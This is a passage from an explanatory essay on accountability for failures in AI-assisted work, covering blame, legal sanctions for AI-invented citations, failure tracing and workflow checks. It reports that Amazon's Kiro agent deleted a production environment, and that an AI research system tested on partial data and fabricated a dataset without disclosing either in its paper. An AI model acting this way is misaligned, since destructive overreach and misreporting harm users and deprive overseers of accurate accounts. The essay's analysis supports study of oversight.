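A convincing study would record how much of each change an AI wrote, the change's size and risk, who reviewed it and whether it later caused an incident. It would follow changes for at least a year, because the defects that matter most may appear only on a busy day or with an unusual supplier. The people who trace an incident to a change should not know whether AI wrote it, since someone who expects AI to be at fault will check AI-written changes first.

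Comparing similar changes within one company would remove many of the differences between companies. Randomly choosing which tasks may use AI would be better, but the trial would have to be large. If 1 percent of ordinary changes cause incidents and AI raises that to 1.5 percent, a trial needs about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. METR's first trial of developers' speed had 246 tasks in total. A large software company makes enough changes for such a trial, and many of these companies already log most of the necessary information.

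METR discovered in its second trial that developers who will work without AI have become hard to find. A company could instead let everyone use AI, randomly assign changes to a quick or a thorough review, and compare the incidents. This would show how many production failures a thorough review prevents, which a company can act on whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. It would not show whether people write safer code than AI systems.

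## Who is held responsible when approved AI output fails?

People usually decide who was at fault for a production failure long before anyone has that kind of data. Suppose the invoice firm's AI system misreads a bank account number and the firm pays €5,000 to a stranger. The clerk's name is on the approval. Her manager allowed two minutes per invoice, an engineer left the original document off the approval screen, and a software company sold the firm the system, but none of them handled that payment.

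### The moral crumple zone

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is often the person nearest to the system, and that blaming them protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

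One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators in the control room thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

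On 11 April the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* carried the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators had made the accident worse. But no indicator in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed, and the operators had to infer the level of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging but had left the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

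The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The screen wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technicians gave it again. Newspapers blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction. Investigators had also traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, about two years after the first overdose.

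The reviewer of an AI draft is in a weaker position than those technicians. A wrong payment has a named approver who could usually have checked the original, and the error may come to light before anyone has examined how the firm set up the system. In the case of the invented football match, the police chief first blamed one individual, although his most senior colleagues had approved the report. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. She also studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

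### Requiring a reviewer who can't do the job

Many governments allow algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" for some uses of facial recognition.

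Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them, for reasons like those in the section on reviewers. If he is right, adding a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to the reviewer, a low-level employee who had no say in buying the system.

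He would still allow governments to use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to publish its reasons for using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. The invoice firm could similarly measure the clerk's catch rate before relying on her.

The argument is strongest for predictions, which are among Green's main examples. A judge can't look up whether a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending is right. The clerk can compare an account number with the invoice, and a lawyer can look up a case, so oversight is much more likely to work for this kind of AI output. But a reviewer would have to read a 300-page contract to be sure that a two-page summary of it leaves out nothing important.

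### What a signature promises

Defenders of individual responsibility reply that a professional who signs something has accepted a duty to check it. Nobody forces a lawyer to file a brief she hasn't read. Her client pays for her judgement, and the court relies on her signature because it can't repeat all her research. If a mistake by an assistant or a machine excused her, the signature would mean little, and she would have less reason to check. The duty requires only a reasonable effort, which people can make even if they sometimes miss errors.

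American courts have had many chances to apply this reasoning. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, typically fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The cases come from dozens of countries, though coverage of the United States is the most complete, and involve both lawyers and people who represented themselves.

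The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Delays in finding and recording decisions may explain part of the decline. The database also omits false citations that nobody noticed.

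In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania had to decide which of three people was responsible for such errors. An online retailer facing a trademark suit had hired a New York lawyer. She wasn't a member of the Pennsylvania court's bar, so a local lawyer had to vouch for her and sign the filings too. She asked a recent law graduate at her firm to research a motion and double-check every citation. The graduate used two AI research tools made for lawyers. Both lawyers then signed the motion without reading the cases.

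The judge's staff found eight faulty citations. Some of the cases didn't support the point or came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some quotations were inaccurate. Opposing counsel had already flagged one false quotation, and the same day the New York firm discovered that the graduate had secretly used AI in two other cases. But the lawyer didn't recheck the motion, and a week later she filed another brief supporting it. She fired the graduate after the judge demanded an explanation.

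She argued that she had reasonably trusted the graduate's assurances and that the court had given her only three business days. Kearney rejected both arguments. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts, and they can't delegate that duty. On timing, he noted that the dispute had begun in July and that the retailer had contacted her firm weeks before the motion was due.

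He fined her $4,000, which she had to pay herself, and called the firing "a misallocation of responsibility". The local lawyer paid no fine because he had accepted responsibility, taken a course on AI and arranged to get future filings at least 48 hours before the deadline. But he had to send the decision to a local lawyers' association as a warning to others.

The graduate was the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone. The rule that the signer is responsible moved the legal blame up to someone with more control, but the graduate still lost the job. Other courts have gone further. Kearney cites a California decision that fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed without checking $10,000.

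The rule can also harm people who had no control. In the New York trademark case *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a lawyer kept filing false citations after repeated warnings from Judge Failla. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in one of his briefs did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Failla entered a default judgment against his client, which therefore lost without a ruling on its defence. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

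Judge Kearney held that negligence was enough for a sanction, while Judge Failla held that a court acting on its own initiative must find bad faith. She found bad faith because the lawyer knew his method was very likely to produce false citations and used it anyway.

### How people share out blame in experiments

Unlike judges, the colleagues, customers and newspaper readers who blame someone after a failure usually don't have to give reasons, but experiments give some idea of how they decide whom to blame.

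In "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

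When a reviewer approves an AI error, the situation resembles an accident in which both the driver and the automated car were at fault, since the AI made the mistake and the reviewer let it through. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty systems, and suggested that national law might have to set safety standards instead.

In "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists" (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient. The table shows the share of participants who sided with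 the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

It helped the radiologist little or not at all if the AI had made the same mistake, but the radiologist was much more likely to lose the case if the AI had been right. Radiologists who worry about lawsuits therefore have a reason to accept an AI's findings against their own judgement, even when the AI raises many false alarms. The clerk's case is closest to the middle row, because she and the AI system both got the payment wrong. That result suggests that the AI's part in the error would do little to excuse her.

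Both experiments measured reactions to short descriptions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which could change how they divide the blame.

### Amazon and the deleted environment

When a failure happens inside a company, outsiders may never see the evidence they would need to assign blame. In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran.

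The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Its article, reposted under the line *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cited employees who said Amazon treated the tools as an extension of the person operating them. The newspaper added that the tools had the same permissions as that person, and that the engineers in both incidents did not need a colleague's approval, which is normally required.

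An Amazon spokesperson rejected this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The company said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

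Amazon also disputed the scale of the incident. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's statement that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said the second incident had not affected any AWS service that customers use.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. In the statements quoted by these outlets, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the outage, but not that Kiro deleted the environment. In dependability engineering terms, the excessive permissions were a dormant fault, and Kiro's decision activated it. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious agent would have prevented the outage.

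Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But the choice of tool depends on how likely a person would have been to do so, and Amazon's statement gives no figures for comparison. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources whose motives readers can't judge.

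"User error" is also vague. It could mean a mistake by the engineer who ran Kiro or by whoever set the permissions, and either way it suggests that one person was at fault. Amazon's practical response was better than its wording. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon added "numerous safeguards" afterwards, which makes sense only if the system was partly at fault.

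A series of outages hit Amazon's retail business in early 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a run of incidents. It also reported a new rule requiring a senior engineer to approve such changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that none had involved AI-written code.

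That reply leaves open other ways AI could have contributed, since an engineer can follow an AI tool's bad advice, or let it run a command, without releasing any code that it wrote. According to the *Financial Times*, the Kiro outage came from deleting an environment, not from faulty new code. But if only one incident involved AI at all, AI can't explain the whole series.

The reported rule would put senior engineers in the clerk's position. If a senior engineer had to approve 30 changes a day on top of her own work, she would catch few defects, and the company would mainly use her signature to assign blame. With enough time and the freedom to refuse changes, she could prevent some of the failures.

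### Blaming AI for ordinary failures

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a failure that had other causes. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed worldwide. Email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and some British hospitals cancelled operations, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

Commentators brought up AI before anyone outside Microsoft knew the cause. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, pointed out that AI writes at least 30 percent of Microsoft's new code and wrote that the company had sacrificed a third of its employees to AI. He admitted that nobody could yet say whether those employees would have prevented the outage. The "third" overstates the job losses. By his own figures, Microsoft had cut 2 percent of its workforce in July and offered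 buyouts to 7 percent in May and 27 percent in October. Employees can decline a buyout, and the October offer was only weeks old.

Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* asked whether companies rely too much on AI-written code, but noted that Microsoft had not attributed the outage to such code.

According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Microsoft said a fix installed in July contained a defect that could make its gateway servers, which handle traffic to its services, stop responding under certain loads. The company also said that Teams moved its traffic onto the gateway that email also used about 15 hours before the outage, and that nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. When servers began to fail, an automatic system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too.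 At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the affected servers were unresponsive.

The defect had been in production for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's tests missed it because it was worst on new machines with many processor cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the responsible executive, as explaining that the tests "tended to focus on our weaker hardware". A mechanism that should have contained the failure also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones so that a failure can't spread as far.

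During the outage, Microsoft described the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Microsoft sells AI products, so people may reasonably want further evidence. None of these reports identifies who or what wrote the July fix. If AI writes 30 percent of the code, the chance that it wrote this fix is perhaps three in ten, which is too low to justify blaming it. Even if AI did write the fix, the same tests on the same old hardware would have missed the same defect in code written by a person.

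A dormant defect, missing spare capacity and a safeguard that makes things worse are a familiar combination. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. International Business Times also mentions failures at AWS, the bank Chase and United Airlines in the same month, but it gives no common cause, and the timing alone doesn't establish a trend. Restricting AI-written code in response to the outage would not have fixed Microsoft's tests, which used the wrong hardware.

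### What European law will require of oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

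These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July.

Article 14 goes further than many of the policies Green criticised because it requires providers to make oversight possible, rather than only requiring a person to be present. It still sets no minimum catch rate. Neither article explicitly mentions time, although "support" could include it. Ordinary invoice processing isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so neither article would protect the clerk.

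### A test of fair blame

How much blame a reviewer deserves for a defect depends on whether she had the time, information, skill and authority to catch it. If she lacked any of these, most of the blame belongs to whoever could have provided it. The table applies this test to five payments that the clerk at the invoice firm approved.

| What went wrong | What she lacked | Who is mainly responsible |
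|---|---|---|
| The account number differed from the invoice on her screen, on a quiet day | Nothing | The clerk |
| The same error, with 400 payments waiting | Time | The manager who set the staffing |
| The approval screen didn't show the original invoice | Information | Whoever designed the screen |
| The invoice fell under a tax rule nobody had taught her | Skill | Whoever gave her the job without training |
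| She had doubts, but the software pays at five o'clock regardless | Authority | Whoever set that rule |

The New York lawyer who fired the graduate could have read the cases in time, knew how to assess them and was free not to sign. But the operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. A Delaware case was less clear. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in violation of their professional duties over invented authorities but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. He was short of time, but he could have refused to sign.

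The clerk may not be free to stop approving payments she can't check properly, because she could lose her job. She can reasonably be expected to tell her manager that she doesn't have enough time to check them, and if he does nothing, he is then responsible.

Hindsight makes the test harder to apply because almost any error looks easy to catch once someone has pointed it out. By the earlier estimate, checking each invoice for four minutes instead of two would prevent about 39 of the week's 56 escapes. But checking and repair would then take about 89 hours, more than two full-time clerks can provide. Those 39 escapes therefore result from the firm's decision about how much checking to pay for, even if the clerk could have caught any one of them. Blaming her for a particular error is fair only if a competent clerk working at the same pace would normally have caught it.

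## How can investigators find the step where a failure began?

When the invoice firm sends a wrong payment, people usually learn first who approved it, because the clerk's name is in the record. She acted last and could have stopped the payment, but a reviewer could have stopped any error that passes review, so her approval doesn't explain why this payment was wrong. To prevent the next failure, the firm needs to find where this one began, which is a separate question from whether she deserves blame.

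### Human error as a starting point

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker treats a human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in a system. The error is where an investigator starts asking questions, above all why the action made sense to the person at the time. In *Behind Human Error*, David Woods, Dekker and their co-authors describe "human error" as a label people apply once they know the outcome.

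The clerk may have seen a supplier, an account and an amount that all agreed with each other. If so, approving the payment was reasonable, and investigators would learn more by asking why the wrong record looked so consistent.

An investigator can always trace a failure one step further back, from the clerk who approved the payment to the AI system that misread the invoice, to the scanner, to the manager who bought the scanner. The facts of the failure don't determine where to stop. A firm that wants fewer failures can sensibly stop at the earliest fault it can fix. Sometimes that will be the clerk's own work, for instance if she approved 100 payments in a minute on a quiet day.

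### Primary and propagated errors

An automated vehicle works in stages: cameras and laser sensors record the road, software detects objects in the data, and more software works out where those objects are. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify errors in these stages by where they come from. An error is *primary* if a stage makes it by itself, such as missing a car in a clear image. An error is *propagated* if bad input from an earlier stage triggered it, such as missing a car because the image was too noisy.

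An error log doesn't show which kind each error is, so the model estimates it from timing. A stage makes primary errors at a constant rate λ₀, and each upstream error temporarily raises its error rate:

λ(*t*) = λ₀ + Σ *αβ*e^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ⱼ))

Here *t*ⱼ is the time of an upstream error, *α* is the average number of later errors it triggers, and *β* is how quickly its influence fades. The chance that an error at time *t* is primary is λ₀/λ(*t*).

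When one error follows another, the timing is only weak evidence that the first caused the second. In one of the paper's simulations, a later stage makes 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time. Two upstream modules make 0.2 each, and each upstream error triggers an average of 0.3 more in the later stage, so about a fifth of the later stage's errors come from upstream. But if a single upstream error has just occurred, with no others recently, an error that follows immediately has only a 15 percent chance of coming from it.

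Pan and colleagues warn that a model that ignores propagation can underestimate the risk that the whole system fails. The invoice firm could underestimate or overestimate its errors, depending on how it measured them. Suppose its AI system misreads the supplier's name on 50 of 1,000 invoices and books 45 of those to the wrong account. Of the 950 invoices it reads correctly, it books 19, or 2 percent, to the wrong account. If the firm tested the account step only on correctly read invoices, it would expect 20 wrong accounts per 1,000 invoices instead of 64. If it instead took each step's accuracy from its log (95 percent and 93.6 percent) and multiplied them as though the errors were independent, it would expect 111 invoices with at least one error instead of 69.

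Counting errors separately also leads teams to spend repair money on the wrong step. Perfect reading would prevent 44 wrong accounts, while removing all of the account step's primary errors would prevent only 19. The account step looks worse because the log contains 64 account errors and 50 reading errors.

Pan and colleagues tested the model by injecting detection errors into a driving simulator and predicting how many location errors would follow. When the injected errors came in bursts, as in passing fog, the model predicted much better than standard reliability models, which don't account for upstream errors. When the errors came steadily, it did about as well as the others. The model also assumes that an old error soon loses its influence. This suits driving better than office work, because a vehicle gets new images all the time, whereas a wrong price in the invoice firm's records stays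 there until someone corrects it.

### Correcting one result at a time

A firm that has kept the input and output of every step can trace a single failure more directly. An investigator works out what each step should have produced, corrects one wrong result, and reruns the later steps on a copy of the system so that the test doesn't send a second payment. She repeats this for each wrong result. The failure began at the earliest step whose correction changes the outcome.

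*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the origin.

Suppose Brandt Painting sends the invoice firm a bill for €4,000. The firm holds back 10 percent of every building bill until someone has inspected the work, so it should pay €3,600 now. Instead it pays the full amount.

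| Step | Recorded result | Correct result | Outcome if only this result is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Brandt Printing | Brandt Painting | €3,600 paid |
| Assign the account | Office supplies | Building maintenance | €3,600 paid |
| Match the order | Order 5512 | Order 5512 | Nothing to correct |
| Prepare the payment | €4,000 | €3,600 | €3,600 paid |
| Approve the payment | Approved | Refused | Nothing paid yet |

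Four corrections would have prevented the wrong payment, including the clerk's refusal. The earliest is correcting the supplier's name. With the right name, the AI system chooses the right account and the later steps are also correct, so the wrong account and the wrong amount were propagated errors. If the investigator had stopped at the account code, the firm might have rewritten its instructions for choosing accounts, which were fine.

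The procedure identifies the step where the error began, but the investigator still has to find out why the AI system misread the name, perhaps by running other invoices from Brandt or other faded scans through it. The procedure also doesn't show where somebody could have stopped the error. Order 5512 was for painting, so the information needed to notice the mistake was available at the matching step.

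### Where tracing goes wrong

The procedure assumes that a step gives the same result every time, but AI systems often don't. Suppose the account step chooses the wrong account in 30 percent of runs even when it has the right name. An investigator corrects a harmless mistake in the invoice date and reruns the later steps once. The payment has a 70 percent chance of coming out right. If it does, the wrong date will look like the cause of the failure.

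Investigators can rerun the workflow many times with and without the correction and compare the results. If about 14 of 20 runs succeed either way, the date didn't cause the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, reruns a step repeatedly in this way and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests used artificial failures with known causes, which is a reasonable start but doesn't show how well it would work on real ones.

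Some failures need two causes. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill by post and by email, and the firm's duplicate check misses the duplicate because of the mismatch between "00417" and "417" described earlier. Correcting either problem would prevent the double payment. Under the earliest-correction rule, the failure began with the supplier's second copy, which the firm can't control.

Two faults can also hide each other. If the AI system misreads Brandt's name and the firm's supplier table also lists Brandt Painting under office supplies, correcting the name alone won't fix the result. The investigator would then rule out the reading step and repair only the table, and the next misread invoice would fail again.

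*Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each correction adds across every possible order of corrections. In both examples, each fault gets half of the responsibility. Calculating the values exactly requires the outcome of every combination of corrections, and ten steps have 1,024 combinations, so the tool estimates them. The firm also can't tell from an equal split which fault is cheaper to fix.

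Missing records can make tracing impossible. In the Birmingham police case, an officer threw away the notes from a video call, so nobody can correct and rerun that step. Even complete records may not be enough if the AI model is no longer available. When Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested an AI research system for the preprint of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, they had to replace its usual coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it had been deprecated. A firm investigating a two-year-old payment may have the same problem.

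### How well AI systems find the faulty step

Tracing a failure by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems where several AI agents work together. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and the step responsible. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The benchmark's reference answers are therefore expert judgements about what a correction would have changed.

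Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the same agents and steps. The table averages the results over two groups of systems, with and without telling GPT-4o the right answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Judge one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
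| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and reading the whole log was worse. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the log. In systems with at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step in 25.5 percent of cases when it judged one step at a time and was given the correct answer to the task. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to almost zero.

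The results look more useful if a rough location is enough. In the group with longer logs, reading the whole log located the error to within five steps 43 percent of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which agent in that group caused the most failures, because mistakes about single cases partly cancelled out. A firm could therefore learn which step needs work from a batch of traces, even if it couldn't trust the diagnosis of any single trace.

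These results are from 2025 and used an old model, and specialised methods have improved since. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. The system uses a language model's internal activity as the model reads a log to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the origin of the failure. On Who&When, it found the right step more often than the next-best method, by 5.65 percentage points in the shorter logs and 9.19 in the longer ones. The 9.19-point lead is larger than the best score on the longer logs in the original results table, which was 8.8 percent.

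Jin and colleagues also looked at why the step where a failure began is hard to find. In the representations that earlier methods used, it looked much like the steps around it. They point out that such a step can seem plausible at first because its consequences appear only later, a difficulty that reviewers also have with a tidy draft.

The scoring rules affect how good these methods look. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. A strict score can also be too harsh. *DeFA* (2026) uses 300 cases from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and reports that some have several acceptable answers, as one would expect if some failures have more than one cause.

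ReCast and the three original methods only read logs. The invoice firm can correct a result and rerun four steps, which gives it much better evidence than a ranking of suspicious steps.

### An audit with and without the records

Investigators can also use records to find faults in work that looks finished. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied two AI systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

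A paper can omit how its results were produced, as an experiment in the preprint by Luo and colleagues shows. They secretly made 30 percent of the test labels wrong, which limited honest accuracy to about 70 percent. One system reported 71 percent, but its code showed that it had tested its method on only part of the data, which its paper didn't mention. In another run, the system made up a dataset to save time and again left this out of the paper.

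Luo and colleagues then built an auditor to look for five kinds of fault, including undisclosed changes to data and choosing which experiments to report by their test results. With the manuscript alone, the auditor was right 53.7 percent of the time. With the logs and code as well, it was right 81.5 percent of the time. Half of the examples were faulty, so a coin toss would have scored about 50 percent. (The preprint gave earlier figures of 51 and 74 percent.)

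The auditor was an AI system, so the figures don't measure how well human reviewers would do. The researchers also gave it detection rules for each fault and planted some of the faults themselves. They say the auditor might miss faults that nobody told it to look for.

Half the examples were faulty, so the 81.5 percent figure also overstates how useful the auditor would be in practice. If only 5 percent of papers were faulty and the auditor were equally accurate on both kinds, it would flag 41 of the 50 faulty papers in 1,000 but also 176 sound ones, and someone would have to check all 217. Still, the comparison supports keeping records, because the same auditor did far better with them on the same kinds of fault.

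### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a dirty scanner makes the invoice firm's AI system misread 40 invoices a week. The clerk catches 28 of them, and the firm sends out 12 wrong payments. Cleaning the scanner would prevent these misreadings, but the firm decides that the clerk was careless and sends her on a course. She then catches 32 a week and spends more than four hours a week correcting them, while the firm still sends out eight wrong payments a week, or about 400 a year.

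The course also makes the fault harder to find. Wrong payments have fallen by a third, so the diagnosis seems right and the investigation ends. As the clerk gets better at correcting misread names, fewer complaints prompt anyone to check the scanner. If her attention slips again, the firm will probably conclude that she needs another course.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake. If it replaces the scanner when the clerk has been approving payments without reading them, errors from every other source will still get through.

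The firm can save time by tracing only the escapes that cause production failures. At the experts' rate of 27 minutes per failure, tracing all 50 of the week's escapes from the first example would take about 23 hours, if the firm could find them. Tracing the ten that cause production failures would take four and a half hours. After a month the firm would have about 40 traces, enough to show whether most of the failures began at the same step.

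## Which changes to a workflow reduce failures?

Once the invoice firm knows where most of its failures begin, it can choose a remedy. As before, the AI system's four steps are each 95 percent accurate. The clerk spends two minutes on each payment and catches 70 percent of the week's 185 wrong ones, missing 56. The table shows how several changes would affect the number of missed errors and the hours clerks spend on checking and repair.

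| Change | Escapes per week | Clerks' hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 51 |
| The clerk catches 80% of defects | 37 | 64 |
| Each step is right 97% of the time | 34 | 44 |
| An automatic check finds 60% of defects, independently of the clerk | 22 | 55 |
| The same check finds only defects the clerk would have found | 56 | 51 |
| A second clerk checks against the original invoice | 17 | 89 |
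| A second clerk checks the first clerk's approved record | 36 | 87 |

The 80 percent row assumes the catch rate rises with checking time as in Lijo's model, so the clerk needs about 40 more seconds per invoice. The second clerk catches 70 percent of the remaining errors if she works from the invoice. If she reads the approved record first, we assume she accepts half of the remaining errors without thinking.

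The automatic check finds 111 defects in both of its rows. It would leave no escapes if those 111 included every defect the clerk misses. A check that found only 37 defects, all of which she misses, would leave 19 escapes, fewer than the independent check leaves. The firm should therefore choose a check that finds the defects the clerk tends to miss, even if another check would find more in total.

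Making each step more accurate reduces both the escapes and the hours, provided the clerk stays alert as errors become rarer. With 97 percent accuracy at each step and the independent check, there would be 14 escapes and the work would take 47 hours. That is better than hiring a second clerk, although the table doesn't include the cost of improving the steps and building the check.

### Fixed rules and reconciliations

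A fixed rule works best when it compares the AI system's output with something the system did not produce. The firm's software could refuse a payment if the bank account differs from the one on file, if the amount exceeds the purchase order, or if the firm has already paid an invoice with the same number, ignoring leading zeros. A reconciliation compares two sets of records afterwards. For example, the firm could check its books each month against suppliers' statements of what it owes. This can find an error from any step because the suppliers' figures come from outside the workflow, but the firm may already have paid by then.

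Rules catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, and they depend on accurate records. If the price on file were €11 when the correct price was €14, a price rule would reject every correct invoice.

Morris and colleagues place such rules between the steps as *contracts*. A contract specifies what must be true before a step starts and what will be true when it ends, and the software connects two steps only if the first step's output meets the second's requirements. A contract requiring amounts in cents would have stopped the programming change that distorted the firm's cash forecasts. But a contract can't ensure that a correctly formatted amount is the right one. Morris and colleagues also have not yet tested the part of their system that proves contracts in advance.

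### An experiment with human decision points

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested the use of fixed code and human decisions in AI-assisted social science. AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 280 research runs, each meant to go from a research question to a draft paper. The runs used four datasets: UK Biobank, two Chinese health surveys, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

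In 100 of the runs, the agents wrote their own code for the data and the statistics, and moved from one stage to the next without approval. In another 100, fixed code did the data work and the estimation, and a person decided which question to study, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether to publish. Three experts who didn't know which workflow had produced each result found critical failures in 72 percent of the unsupervised runs and 16 percent of the supervised ones.

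The 16 percent figure depends on a scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve the study because of a flaw. This makes sense for measuring how much bad research reaches readers, but only the supervised workflow could benefit from the rule, because nobody could stop a study in the other one.

The experts' separate ratings make it possible to compare the workflows without the rule.

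| Share of runs | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 17% | 63% |
| The method could not support a causal claim | 35% | 69% |
| Results, text or references did not agree | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

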